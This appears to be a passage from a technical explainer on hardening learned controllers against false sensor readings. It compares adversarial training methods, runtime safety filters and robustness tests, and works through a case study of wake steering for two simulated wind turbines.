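| Alternating | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| Alternating and memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
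| All three | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

Combining alternating training, memory and the penalty gave the highest worst-case score on every robot. On the four-legged Ant, alternating training with memory scored 716, and adding the penalty raised this to 3,765. Ant has 111 readings, ten times as many as Hopper, so its adversary has much more to learn and probably gave the controller weaker practice.

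A later, more thorough test was less favorable to alternating training. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) tested each controller against 2,328 learned adversaries, where earlier papers had typically used between 30 and about 200. The next table shows five of the six methods compared. Training times are for HalfCheetah and are given as multiples of ordinary training time.

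| Method | Time | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity penalty | 1.9 | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| WocaR | 2.1 | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Alternating, adversary picks readings | 2.1 | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| Alternating, adversary picks misleading commands | 3.9 | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
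| Advis | 1.4 | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis, the paper's own method, reuses the runs collected during ordinary training. It gives more weight to runs whose commands resemble those a false reading would cause, then estimates the worst-case score from the weighted average. This requires no adversary or extra simulation. Its worst-case scores are the best in the table, but on Hopper and Walker2d it scores lowest when the sensor readings are accurate.

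The poor results for alternating training partly reflect the setup. Each method used two million simulation steps and a small network without memory. Andam and colleagues also tested alternating training without the sensitivity penalty, so they did not test the combination that had done best in 2021. Neither study limited how fast the errors could change, so neither table shows how well these controllers handle drift.

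### Forgetting

Training a controller against one adversary can make it lose its ability to handle others, or to work with accurate sensors. Suppose a drone has two altimeters, A and B, and the adversary can falsify one of them. The controller scores 100 if it relies on the accurate altimeter and 0 if it relies on the false one. If the adversary falsifies A, the controller learns to rely on B. The adversary then switches to falsifying B, the controller goes back to relying on A, and the cycle can continue without producing a better controller.

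*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* describes a related weakness of alternating training. The adversary learns from runs of the current controller, but the controller keeps changing, so the adversary is always adapted to an earlier version.

Retraining a controller against an adversary can severely reduce its performance in ordinary conditions. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), players of a team combat game lost every match against an adversary. After retraining against it, they won 80%, but their win rate without an attack fell from 95% to 35%. The adversary acted within the game and did not falsify sensors, but in both cases forgetting occurs because the network no longer gets enough training in ordinary conditions. Quick and colleagues also saw forgetting in wind-farm control.

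Mixing ordinary episodes into the training is the simplest remedy. If a fraction p of the episodes contains an adversary, training maximizes

(1 − p) · clean score + p · score under attack.

Suppose a fast gait scores 100 with accurate sensors and 20 under attack, while a careful gait scores 60 in both cases. Training favors the careful gait once p exceeds one half. With p = 1, clean performance doesn't count. *Learning What to Fail On* (2026), a study outside the field of control, got its best results with about one original example for every four adversarial ones. A suitable ratio for a robot could be quite different, since it depends on how much clean performance the operator is willing to give up.

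Training with weaker attacks can also help. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a robot on a narrow bridge that cannot learn to cross if its readings become useless there. The method weakens the attack in such critical situations to keep the task solvable. At intermediate settings, it preserved performance without attacks and produced more robust controllers than attacks of a fixed or random size. But if real errors can be large on the bridge, the controller still needs a better sensor or a rule to stop.

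Gradually increasing the difficulty of training has worked for simulated driving. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) trained a driving controller in increasingly difficult traffic. In ordinary recorded traffic, the controller completed 77% of its route on average, compared with 67% for one trained with another adversarial method. The adversary controlled other vehicles, not sensor readings.

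### Training against a population of adversaries

Keeping old adversaries stops the controller from cycling between the same strategies. In the altimeter example, suppose a third controller averages A and B and scores 60 whichever one is falsified. If the adversary falsifies each altimeter half the time, relying on either one scores only 50, so training favors averaging.

Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, a study from 2023–24, used this idea against errors that change gradually. Their algorithm, GRAD, keeps a growing set of controllers and another of adversaries:

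1. Run every controller against every adversary and record the average scores in a table.
2. Calculate a Nash equilibrium from the table. This gives each controller and adversary a probability, such that neither side could do better by changing only its own probabilities.
3. Train a new controller against adversaries drawn with those probabilities, and add it to the set.
4. Train a new adversary in the same way against the controllers, and add it to its set.
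5. Fill in the new scores and repeat until neither side can find a substantially better response.

The final result may be several controllers, each with a probability. An engineer who wants to install only one of them has to test it separately, because the equilibrium applies to the mixture.

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium if episodes have a finite length and the controller chooses from a fixed number of commands. Each round before that point must add a new strategy, and only finitely many exist. But the number of rounds can grow exponentially, and the proof doesn't cover the experiments because the robots' joint commands were continuous.

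The experiments used five simulated bodies: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. The adversary's errors had a size limit of ε and a rate limit of ε/5 per step, reduced to ε/10 in some of the simpler tasks. With a rate limit of ε/5, an error takes at least ten steps to move from one extreme to the other. The simulators' steps last between 8 and 50 milliseconds, so these errors can reverse in half a second or less. They change more slowly than errors that jump at every step, but much faster than typical temperature drift.

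Liang and colleagues trained each type of controller ten times, chose the one with median robustness and trained new adversaries against it. Under rate-limited errors in the readings, GRAD's average score was 45% higher than the strongest alternative's. The alternatives included WocaR and two versions of alternating training, one of which had also trained with rate-limited errors. Without an adversary, GRAD performed about as well as the alternatives. It also did better when the adversary altered the commands instead of the readings, by 40% on Humanoid with a rate limit and 17% without one.

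Another test applied the rate limit to the average of the last ten errors. GRAD again had the highest score on every body, but its lead over the best alternative ranged from 5% on HalfCheetah to 36% on Humanoid. GRAD trained for 10 million steps on the simpler bodies and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, compared with 2 to 10 million for alternating training, so some of its advantage may come from the extra experience. Training took about 20 hours on one graphics processor for the simpler bodies and 40 for Ant and Humanoid.

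WocaR, which had trained against errors without a rate limit, scored lowest when the errors had to change slowly, with a rate limit of 0.02, and its score rose as Liang and colleagues loosened the limit. An adversary with a looser limit can still choose every slow sequence, so the higher scores must mean that it failed to find the most harmful sequences, not that faster errors are less dangerous. Liang and colleagues suggest that a tight limit makes the search easier by leaving fewer choices at each step. They also observed the WocaR Humanoid falling to one side when the errors kept pushing in the same direction.

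A controller trained and tested against errors that can jump may still fail when errors drift, even though drift is among the errors that such training allows. It is safer to train against a population of adversaries with several different limits on how fast the error can change, along with ordinary episodes and random errors.

*TCRL*, the 2026 study of balls and cars, extends this work to controllers with safety constraints. It estimates the worst future safety cost much as WocaR estimates the worst score, and discourages strongly correlated rewards, which an adversary could use to plan its attack. In the task where random-noise training led to a safety cost of 140 under rate-limited errors, TCRL reduced the cost to 1.6, while training against an adversary without a rate limit reduced it to 29.

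That adversary was probably weak, though. It was meant to lower the reward and raise the safety cost, yet the TCRL controller earned more reward under attack than with accurate readings in all four tasks. In each task, the increase in reward far outweighed the small increase in safety cost, so leaving the readings unchanged would have met the adversary's objective better. Xu and colleagues attribute the higher reward to the controller's cautious strategy. The rate limit also grows during the episode with the size of earlier errors, and it has no effect once it exceeds 2ε.

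### Limits that training cannot remove

The machine and its sensors sometimes limit what any controller can achieve. *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?* (Xu, Lee and colleagues, 2021) studied this with a simulated pole balanced on a cart. A camera measured the position of the highest visible point on the pole, and hiding the top made the task harder.

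The position of a low point mostly reflects where the cart is and reveals little about the pole's tilt. If the pole has length ℓ and the visible point is at height ℓ₀, the worst sensor error causes a motion of that point at least

|(pq − 1)/(p − q)|

times as large as the error, measured over the whole run. Here p = 1 + Δt√((M + m)g/(Mℓ)) describes how fast the pole falls, and q = 1 + Δt√(g/(ℓ − ℓ₀)) depends on how much of it is hidden. M and m are the masses of the cart and pole, g is the acceleration due to gravity, and Δt is the time step. As the camera's view moves down the pole, q approaches p and the fraction grows. The limit applies to neural networks as well as linear controllers, as long as the pole stays nearly upright.

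The researchers compared a reinforcement learning controller, which received the last 200 position estimates, with an H∞ controller based on a model fitted to data. The table gives the average number of steps before failure, out of 500, with the learned controller first. The amplification column gives the formula's value for their one-meter pole, 1 kg cart and 0.02-second time step.

| Visible part | Minimum amplification | Exact position | Depth camera | Color camera |
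|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0 | 500 / 380 | 500 / 396 | 420 / 361 |
| 90% | 2.1 | 500 / 296 | 500 / 241 | 252 / 229 |
| 80% | 2.9 | 500 / 127 | 471 / 90 | 125 / 24 |
| 70% | 3.9 | 89 / 14 | 93 / 4 | 81 / 6 |

The color camera's typical error was only 0.25% of the measured range. The learned controller balanced the pole for 420 steps on average when the whole pole was visible, but for only 125 when the top fifth was hidden. Both the learned controller and the H∞ controller got worse as the visible point moved down the pole. The learned controller lasted longer at every height, mainly because the H∞ controller could recover only from small initial tilts.

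The formula doesn't explain every failure. With 70% of the pole visible, the learned controller lasted only 89 steps even when it was given exact positions, so there was no sensor error to amplify. Xu and colleagues suggest that harder control problems are also harder to learn, because only a nearly perfect controller earns enough reward to learn from. More training might help with that, but it can't reduce the minimum amplification, which can be done by moving the camera so that the top of the pole is in view.

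### Extra sensors and fault detection

An extra sensor is most useful if its errors have different causes from those of the existing sensor. For the drone, a laser that measures the distance to the ground would help more than a second altimeter. The controller also has to train with both sensors, including episodes in which one of them fails, or it may never learn to use the new one.

Fault detection software can predict each reading from earlier readings and commands, and raise an alarm if the difference is too large. This works well for sudden jumps but can miss slow drift. For example, if an altimeter has jitter of up to 0.10 m and the alarm threshold is 0.25 m, a sudden error of 0.50 m triggers the alarm. A drift of 0.001 m per step reaches 0.30 m after 300 steps, but no single change is large enough to trigger it. Comparing the altimeter with the laser over a longer period could catch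 the drift.

An alarm helps only if the machine has a safe response, such as switching to another sensor, slowing down or landing. The controller should train with the detector and this response in place. Otherwise it may give up performance to withstand errors that the detector would have removed, and still be unprepared to lose a sensor.

### Correcting readings while the machine runs

A runtime safety filter is a separate program that changes what a trained controller receives or commands. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, tested both kinds on simulated delivery drones with poor satellite positioning. Each episode had about 65 drones on crossing and merging routes. The learned controller had trained with accurate positions and could only make a drone speed up, slow down or hold its speed. A near-collision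 meant two drones came within 100 m of each other.

The simulated errors made drones seem farther apart and their movements less threatening. The degradation level R ranged from 0, where readings were accurate, to 1, where each position could be wrong by up to 60 m along each axis and each speed by up to 2 m/s. Both filters first calculated the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the readings, assuming a degradation level of R_max.

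The first filter changed the commands. It calculated a safety score from the distance between two drones and their closing speed, and rejected any command that would lower the score too quickly in the next second. This made no measurable difference to the number of near-collisions.

The second filter gave the dangerous situation to the controller as the true one. With R_max = 0.7, it shifted the position it reported for each drone up to 42 m towards the other along each axis. Averaged over all degradation levels, near-collisions fell from 0.24 to 0.02 per episode, and the average minimum separation rose from 250 to 375 m. At R = 1, near-collisions fell from 0.67 to 0.08.

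Zongo and Wei explain the difference by noting that the command filter checked only the next second, while the controller had learned to resolve conflicts over many steps. Overriding one command could disrupt a longer maneuver, but correcting the readings let the controller use what it had learned. Their command filter used a hand-designed safety score and had only three commands to choose from, so a better filter might work. Command filters can also offer a formal guarantee that correcting the readings can't.

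When the satellite signals were good, the second filter raised near-collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode. With 100 episodes per setting, that is an increase from roughly 2 events to 8, so chance may explain part of it. But unnecessary braking could plausibly create new conflicts in dense traffic. Choosing R_max is therefore a compromise. At 0.1, the filter gave little protection once R reached 0.25, and at 1.0, it caused too many false alarms. If the receiver can reliably report its signal quality, the filter could adjust R_max during the flight.

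The filter assumes that headings are correct, and Zongo and Wei warn that false headings could defeat it by making a head-on approach look like a crossing. They did not measure how much the extra caution delayed the drones, or test the filter on a controller hardened in training. They expect the filter and the hardening to complement each other, but a hardened controller may already keep a larger distance when its readings are uncertain. Adding the filter could then cause even more unnecessary braking.

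## A worked case: two wind turbines with false readings

A learned controller can raise a wind farm's output by turning some of its turbines slightly away from the wind. It sets how far they turn using readings of wind speed, wind direction, yaw and power, any of which can be wrong. In their April 2026 study, Quick and colleagues trained controllers for two simulated turbines and let adversaries falsify these readings. In the worst case, the controller trained with procedural noise produced 39% less power than the same turbines without steering, while the best controller trained against adversaries produced 7.9% more.

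### Wakes and wake steering

A turbine takes energy out of the wind and leaves a wake of slower, more turbulent air behind it. Another turbine in that wake produces less power and bears higher loads. *WindGym* (Nilsen, Quick and colleagues, 2026) describes wake steering as misaligning a turbine with the wind to push its wake away from the turbines behind it. The angle between the rotor and the wind is the turbine's yaw offset.

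The turned turbine loses power by the same cosine rule as a turbine with a faulty vane, but turbines downstream can produce noticeably more, according to earlier studies summarized in *Wake Structure of Wind Turbines in Yaw under Uniform Inflow Conditions* (2016). At an offset of 20°, the upstream turbine loses 17% of its power, so steering raises the pair's total output only if the downstream turbine gains more power than the upstream one loses.

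A common wake model shows when this happens. The Technical University of Denmark (DTU) documents several versions of it in DTU's *Gaussian Wake Deficit Models*. The model treats the loss of wind speed as a bell curve across the wake. As a fraction of the free wind speed, the loss is

[1 − √(1 − C/(8s²))] · exp(−y²/(2s²)), with s = kx + ε.

Here x is the distance behind the turbine and y is the distance from the wake's center, both in rotor diameters. C measures how hard the rotor pushes against the wind, s is the width of the wake, k is how fast it widens, and ε is its initial width. The table uses x = 7 and C = 0.8, which makes ε about 0.25. It assumes that power varies with the cube of wind speed and that a 20° turn moves the wake sideways by half a rotor diameter without weakening it.

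| Wake and yaw | Upstream power | Downstream power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow wake (k = 0.02), both facing the wind | 100 | 21 | 121 |
| Narrow wake, upstream turbine turned 20° | 83 | 55 | 138 |
| Wide wake (k = 0.04), both facing the wind | 100 | 52 | 152 |
| Wide wake, upstream turbine turned 20° | 83 | 67 | 150 |

Steering raises the total by 14% with the narrow wake, but the same turn slightly lowers it with the wide one. Turbulence widens the wake by mixing it with the surrounding air, so steering works best in smooth flow.

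Steering also requires an accurate wind direction. Seven rotor diameters downstream, a 4° change in wind direction moves the wake sideways by half a rotor diameter, as much as the whole 20° turn does in this example.

The sign of the offset can matter as much as its size, so an error that makes a controller steer to the wrong side can turn a large gain into a loss. In a field experiment with three turbines in a row, Howland, Quesada and colleagues (*Collective wind farm operation based on a predictive model*, 2022) held the first turbine at fixed offsets for an hour at a time. When the wind blew within 2.5° of north, an offset of +20° raised the row's average power by 28.6%, and an offset of −20° lowered it by 5.1%.

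Gains over a whole farm and a whole year are far smaller, because the wind seldom blows straight along a row. Starting in late 2025, the developer RES ran a trial on a 21-turbine commercial farm. Its *Wake steering at scale* (2026) gives a preliminary gain of 0.6% for the farm and up to 2.5% for some pairs of turbines. *Field experiment for open-loop yaw-based wake steering*, about a trial in Italy, cautions that steering does not yet raise energy production in all wind conditions. It also cites a survey in which experts named validation as the largest barrier to adoption.

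A yearly gain of 0.6% equals about two days of average production. If false readings cut a farm's power by 39%, they would cancel that gain in less than six days.

### The simulated pair

Quick and colleagues ran their tests in WindGym, a simulator for training wind-farm controllers. They placed two turbines with 80 m rotors 560 m (seven rotor diameters) apart, one directly behind the other in a west wind. The layout is realistic. According to *Dependence of optimal wind turbine spacing on wind farm length* (2017), the 80 turbines at the Danish offshore farm Horns Rev have the same rotor diameter and the same spacing along the farm's west–east rows.

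The simulated wind was simpler than at any real site. It blew at 6 to 7 m/s without turbulence, which keeps wakes narrow and favors steering. Large gains in this setting are weak evidence of how much a real farm would gain.

The controller made a decision every 10 seconds, based on the last eleven readings of four signals from each turbine, or 88 numbers in total. The air takes 80 to 93 seconds to travel from one turbine to the other, and the wake moves somewhat more slowly than the free wind. A change in the upstream turbine's yaw therefore takes at least eight decisions to affect the power downstream. The eleven readings, taken 10 seconds apart, span 100 seconds, which is barely enough for the network to connect a yaw change with its effect.

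### Limits on the false readings

The adversary could change each reading up to a maximum error, and by at most a tenth of that maximum per step.

| Reading | Maximum error | Maximum change in 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 4 m/s | 0.4 m/s |
| Wind direction | 10° | 1° |
| Yaw | 20° | 2° |
| Power | 0.5 MW | 0.05 MW |

Once an error has stayed at its maximum for 100 seconds, all eleven stored readings contain the full error, so the controller has no accurate readings for comparison. It can then detect the error only if the signals contradict each other.

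Quick and colleagues also linked the errors in wind direction and yaw, which keeps the false readings physically consistent. The yaw offset is the difference between where the turbine points and where the wind comes from, so an error in the wind direction also causes an error in the yaw offset. Suppose a turbine points to 280° in a wind from 270°. Its true offset is 10°, but if the vane reads 275°, the calculated offset is 5°, even though the turbine's orientation sensor is exact.

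The comparison controller trained with procedural noise whose largest possible bias equaled the adversary's largest error. This makes the comparison fairer, since a controller trained only on small offsets would struggle with large ones.

Controllers trained under the same error limits can still see very different errors, however. If the simulator draws eight biases independently and uniformly from ranges centered on zero, the chance that all eight fall within 10% of their limits in the most harmful direction is (1/20)⁸, or about one in 26 billion. The controller trained with procedural noise probably never trained on anything close to the worst combination of constant biases, let alone one that changed during the episode.

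### Three training schemes

Quick and colleagues compared three ways of training controllers and adversaries together, called Arms Race, Synthetic Self Play and Self-Play. The three differ in which opponents the controller faces.

In an arms race, each new adversary learns to defeat the latest controller, and the next controller trains against that adversary. This gives useful practice, but the controller may forget what it learned earlier.

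The names of the other two schemes come from game-playing programs. DeepMind's AlphaStar, for example, learned the strategy game StarCraft II by playing against current and past versions of itself. Training against a mix of opponents helps prevent forgetting, but each opponent gets a smaller share of the training, and some may be too weak for the controller to learn much from.

Performance with accurate readings fell in some rounds, so a later controller wasn't necessarily better. An engineer using such a scheme should save the controller from every round and test them all, both with accurate readings and under attack.

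### Results under attack

To compare the schemes, Quick and colleagues took the strongest controllers and adversaries from each and added the controller trained with procedural noise. They ran the controllers against the adversaries in five standard wind conditions and averaged the results.

The chosen Arms Race controller, number 7, produced 7.9% more power than the no-steering baseline against its worst opponent. The controller trained with procedural noise produced 39% less than the baseline against its own worst opponent. The comparison also included a worst-case loss of 32%.

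A loss of 39% is far more than the benefit of steering. Both turbines would have to point 32° off the wind to lose that much, assuming their wakes didn't change. Turning the controller off would have been much better than letting it act on the false readings.

In one run that Quick and colleagues examined in detail, an adversary from Self-Play made the downstream turbine's power read zero. This and the other false readings led the controller trained with procedural noise to command yaw offsets so extreme that they would probably have broken a real turbine. Against the same adversary, the Arms Race controller produced 15.76% more power than the baseline.

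The error limits made the zero reading easy to achieve. A fitted power curve that DTU reproduces for the Vestas V80, a 2 MW turbine with an 80 m rotor, gives about 0.21 MW at 6 m/s and 0.38 MW at 7 m/s. Other curves for the same turbine are somewhat higher, but a turbine in a wake receives slower wind than one in the free stream. The permitted error of 0.5 MW was therefore larger than the turbine's likely output, so the adversary could hide all of that output.

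Low power downstream normally means the wake is hitting the second turbine, and the controller plausibly responds by turning the first one further. If the reading stays at zero, no turn appears to be enough, which would explain the extreme commands. Quick and colleagues don't separate the effect of the power reading from that of the other false signals, but replaying the run with one signal falsified at a time would test this explanation.

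A constant bias can't reproduce this failure well, because the error has to change with the true power to keep the reading at zero. The frozen vanes at Perpignan had the same kind of error, except that here the reading is stuck at a value the turbine may never have produced.

### What a wake model or a yaw limit would change

A model-based controller calculates its yaw offsets from a wake model, often in advance, and stores them in a table for each wind speed and direction. If it doesn't use the turbines' power as an input, the zero reading has no effect on it, but errors in wind direction still do. A 10° error would shift the predicted wake sideways by 1.2 rotor diameters at the second turbine. The model would then place the wake almost entirely beside that turbine, so the controller would not steer the wake.

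If the controller then pointed both turbines into the falsely measured wind, they would stand 10° off the true wind and each lose about 4.5% from misalignment. The controller would also miss the benefit of steering. This failure is much milder than a 39% loss, although other direction errors could make the controller steer to the wrong side. The controller does better in this example because it uses fewer readings and has a fixed range of commands, and a designer could give a learned controller both features.

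A simple limit on yaw offsets would be an unreliable safeguard against the extreme commands because it depends on the same sensors. If the yaw reading can be wrong by 20°, a turbine limited to 30° could actually be 50° off the wind, where the cosine rule gives a power loss of 73%. A safer limit would use the turbine's orientation relative to its tower and a wind direction from an independent source, such as a weather mast or the other turbines.

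### How strong the evidence is

The large error limits are the easiest part of the study to criticize. An error of 4 m/s is about 60% of the true wind speed of 6.5 m/s and could produce a reading of 2.5 or 10.5 m/s. *Short and long-term wind turbine power output prediction* (2017) gives 4 m/s as the wind speed at which a V80 connects to the grid, so a reading of 2.5 m/s would be inconsistent with the turbine producing power. Ordinary monitoring software could catch this unless the power reading was also false.

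A working anemometer is much more accurate than these error limits assume, though an iced or broken one may not be. The limits are easier to justify for a hacker, who can send any number the software accepts, but a hacker has no reason to change the readings gradually. The study uses one set of allowed errors for both faulty sensors and hackers. It would need tests with smaller limits to show how much of the 39% loss ordinary sensor errors could cause.

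Five wind conditions is also a small sample, especially since the wind is slow and smooth in all of them. In such a narrow range, a controller may withstand false readings by mostly ignoring them. In the table above, a fixed 20° turn gives a 14% gain with the narrow wake, and it requires measuring only the turbine's orientation. A fixed offset would fail once the wind turned, so comparing the Arms Race controller with a fixed offset would help show whether the controller had learned to use unreliable sensors or had found a command that suits these five cases.

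It would also be useful to compare these results with the worst constant bias. The adversary chose which errors to combine and also changed them over time, so the study doesn't show which did more of the damage. If a well-chosen constant bias alone caused most of the 39% loss, an engineer could add the extreme combinations to ordinary training and might not need a learned adversary.

Quick and colleagues selected controller number 7 because it did well in their tests, so its score probably overstates its performance. Suppose ten controllers are equally good, but luck with the wind conditions and adversaries shifts their scores with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. On average, the best of the ten will score about 8 points above its true level, which is as large as the reported gain of 7.9%. A fair estimate requires testing the controller on wind conditions and adversaries that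 were not used to select it.

The evidence for the ranking of the training schemes is weaker still. Quick and colleagues warn that results varied a great deal with the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and other random choices, and that other seeds would almost certainly give different results. Training also did not converge, so stopping a few rounds earlier or later could have changed which scheme performed best. For a larger farm, the success of Arms Race is a reason to include it in a comparison over many seeds.

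The weakness of the controller trained with procedural noise is better established. A single harmful error sequence is enough to show that training with biases up to a certain size doesn't guarantee safety against changing errors of the same size. Selection and random seeds affect how common such weaknesses are, but they don't invalidate the example. The Arms Race result likewise shows that a controller can keep a gain against all the adversaries in this comparison. Both findings apply to two turbines in one simulator, and Quick and colleagues leave larger farms and field tests to future work.

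### A learned controller in a wind tunnel

A wind-tunnel study from September 2026 comes closer to a real farm. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Wind Farm Control*, Su, Dong and colleagues tested a learned controller on three model turbines with 1.1 m rotors, placed five diameters apart on a turntable that rotated the row relative to the wind. They compressed five days of wind directions from a site in northern Germany into 90 minutes. The direction varied by up to 15° to either side, while the wind speed stayed constant and the turbulence was 6%.

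Su and colleagues trained three controllers in turn on recorded data instead of in a simulator. The first recordings came from turbines that faced the wind or followed one of several model-based tables. Su and colleagues ran each controller in the tunnel and added the new data before training the next. Each controller produced about 10% more power than turbines that always faced the wind. The upstream turbine usually lost power, but the two behind it together gained more than it lost.

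The learned controllers did about as well as the best table and a controller trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The differences were no larger than those among the three learned controllers. Training them took about 5% as long as training with PPO. The experiment is good evidence that a learned controller can steer real wakes in moderately turbulent air, evidence that the simulation of two turbines could not provide.

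The wind tunnel experiment provides little evidence about sensor errors. Su and colleagues did not introduce false readings during the tests, and they reset the tunnel and turbine sensors to zero before and after each run to reduce the effect of drift. Each run lasted about ten minutes, and ten minutes at the experiment's time scale correspond to more than 13 hours in the field. They also took the wind direction from the turntable's angle sensor, whereas a real turbine usually relies on a vane in the disturbed air behind its rotor.

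Training included a mild safeguard against small errors. It penalized the controller for changing its command when its inputs were randomly altered, because earlier versions had responded to small variations with erratic commands. The random changes to each input had a standard deviation one-fifth of that input's own. For wind direction, this would be about 1.7° if the directions were spread evenly across the 30° range. Quick and colleagues let an adversary choose direction errors of up to 10°.

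The wind-tunnel controller had only four inputs: the wind direction and the yaw offsets of the three turbines. It didn't use power readings when choosing commands, so the attack that made the power read zero would not work on it. But Su and colleagues calculated each yaw offset by subtracting the measured wind direction from the turbine's orientation. One faulty direction sensor would therefore falsify all four inputs at once, and the three offsets would still agree with each other.

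The controller is most sensitive to direction errors when the wind is nearly in line with the row. Its gains were highest within about 6° of that line, and the best yaw offset changed sign within about 3° of it. An error of a few degrees could therefore make the controller steer to the wrong side where steering helps most. Adding a slowly changing error to the turntable reading would test this without new hardware.

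Su and colleagues calculated the reward from recorded measurements of power and yaw offsets, so an error in those readings would affect what the controller learns as well as what it does. If a vane has a constant offset throughout the recordings, the controller may learn to compensate for it, because the measured power still shows which commands work. When a technician later corrects the vane, that compensation becomes an equal error in the opposite direction.

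## Testing whether a hardened controller is robust

The best wind-farm controller's 7.9% gain was its lowest against a few selected adversaries. Quick and colleagues also found that, in the same training scheme, the adversary trained against a given controller usually beat it. How robust a controller looks therefore depends on which adversary it is tested against, so a fair assessment needs several kinds of test.

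### Six tests in order

The tests below run roughly from the quickest to the most laborious.

1. Run the controller with accurate sensors. This gives a baseline and shows what the hardening cost. In a maze-navigation benchmark, Wisniewski, Chatzithanos and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Navigation in Denied Sensor Environments*, found that adversarial training helped robots cope with disturbed sensors but generally made them worse in undisturbed mazes.

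2. Add procedural noise, with constant biases that include the extremes of their range. A controller that relies on exact readings can do perfectly in the clean test and fail here.

3. Add random errors that are correlated over time, using several time constants, and freeze some readings partway through a run. These errors can defeat a controller that averages its readings or keeps subtracting an old offset.

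4. Replay errors recorded on real sensors, preferably from days and machines that played no part in the training. Recordings can contain jumps and combinations of faults that nobody thought to model. But a replayed error doesn't respond to the simulated machine's movements, so errors that depend on speed or load may be wrong.

5. Run adversaries that trained against other controllers. They choose harmful patterns deliberately, which neither random draws nor recordings do, and can show that the controller has adapted too closely to its own training adversary.

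6. Freeze the final controller and train a new adversary against it from random weights. This re-attack can find weaknesses that are peculiar to the final controller. In simulated contests between two players, *Adversarial Policies* (2019) describes a player retrained to resist an adversary, and a newly trained adversary that beat it again.

If the engineer retrains the controller after the re-attack, they have to start the re-attack again. The re-attack doesn't replace the random tests, which estimate how often failures occur.

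### A loop that passes 1,000 trials

Suppose the machine in the ringing loop from earlier fails if its deviation reaches 8. With accurate readings, it stays on target. An engineer simulates 1,000 runs of 20 seconds each with procedural noise (σ = 1/3) and a bias anywhere between −1 and +1. Fewer than one such run in a million would fail, so all 1,000 almost certainly pass.

By the 3/N rule from earlier, the engineer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%, but only for errors drawn from this noise model.

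The trials also have to be independent. If the 1,000 runs reuse ten recorded gusts, they amount to little more than ten trials for any failure that depends on the gust. The bound does not hold if the engineer picked the controller because it passed. If ten controllers each fail 0.3% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes all 1,000 runs.

Next, the engineer replaces the procedural noise with a Gauss–Markov error of standard deviation 1/3. With a time constant of 10 seconds, the loop passes again. With a time constant of three steps, a few runs in a hundred fail. An adversary that can change the error by only 0.1 per step makes every run fail, with deviations as high as 10.7. Its errors never exceed 1, whereas the combined error in the test the loop passed with noise and bias sometimes did.

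### Reporting the margin

This loop is linear, so its deviation grows in proportion to the error, and we can calculate the smallest error limit at which failure becomes possible.

| Fastest change per step, as a share of the size limit | Largest deviation for a size limit of 1 | Smallest size limit that allows failure |
|---|---|---|
| None (constant from the start) | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| One tenth | 10.7 | 0.75 |
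| One fifth | 20.8 | 0.39 |
| No rate limit | 31.8 | 0.25 |

The constant bias causes a brief swing to 3.5 before the machine settles at 0.71.

If the real sensor's error stays within 0.5 and changes by at most 0.05 per step, the safety margin is 0.75/0.5, or 1.5. If the error can change by 0.1 per step, the machine can fail even when the error stays within 0.5. A margin therefore means little without its rate limit, and a test report should show performance for a range of error sizes and rate limits. For a neural controller, the tester has to train a new adversary for each combination, because the most harmful error sequence may change with the limits.

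*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026), a software library for attacking learned controllers, offers the area under the curve of performance against error size as a summary. Very different controllers can have the same area. One controller's score might fall steadily from 100 to 0 as the error limit rises from 0 to 1, while another's stays at 100 up to a limit of 0.5 and then drops to 0. Both areas are 50, but the second controller is much better if the sensor is accurate to 0.4 and useless if it is only accurate to 0.6.

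Averages over runs also hide failures. If 99 runs score 100 and one crashes and scores 0, the mean is still 99. Mohan and colleagues' library therefore also reports the score at the worst percentile and the average over the worst runs, known as conditional value at risk. Published results should also include the worst run under the strongest adversary and the error sequence that caused it, so that others can replay the run.

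The score may also leave out important constraints. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of robust training methods, compared two controllers for a robot arm that opens a drawer. Both scored 99.6% on the task, but one kept joint-limit violations within the allowed amount in 84% of episodes and the other in none.

Results also vary with the random seed used in training. Chen and colleagues trained each method with five seeds and tested each controller in 20 episodes per condition. Five seeds give a rough idea of the spread, but if one training run in five produces a fragile controller, there is a 33% chance that five runs include none. The spread matters most for choosing a training method. Anyone installing a particular controller needs tests of that controller, because it can be unsafe even if the median over seeds is good.

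### Signs of a weak adversary

Robustness tests mislead mainly when a weak adversary makes a fragile controller look safe. The Ant controller that combined alternating training, memory and a sensitivity penalty had the best worst-case score in the 2021 comparison, 3,765. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?*, attacked it with the two-stage method described earlier, in which the adversary first picks a misleading direction for the command. Under the same error limit, the controller scored 220, compared with 5,366 under random errors.

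In the video game Pong, a network still scored 20 of a possible 21 points against the older kind of learned adversary, so the network looked almost immune. With the same limit and number of training steps, the two-stage method reduced the score to −21, the lowest possible. The older adversary had to choose a whole false image at every step and had barely learned to do so.

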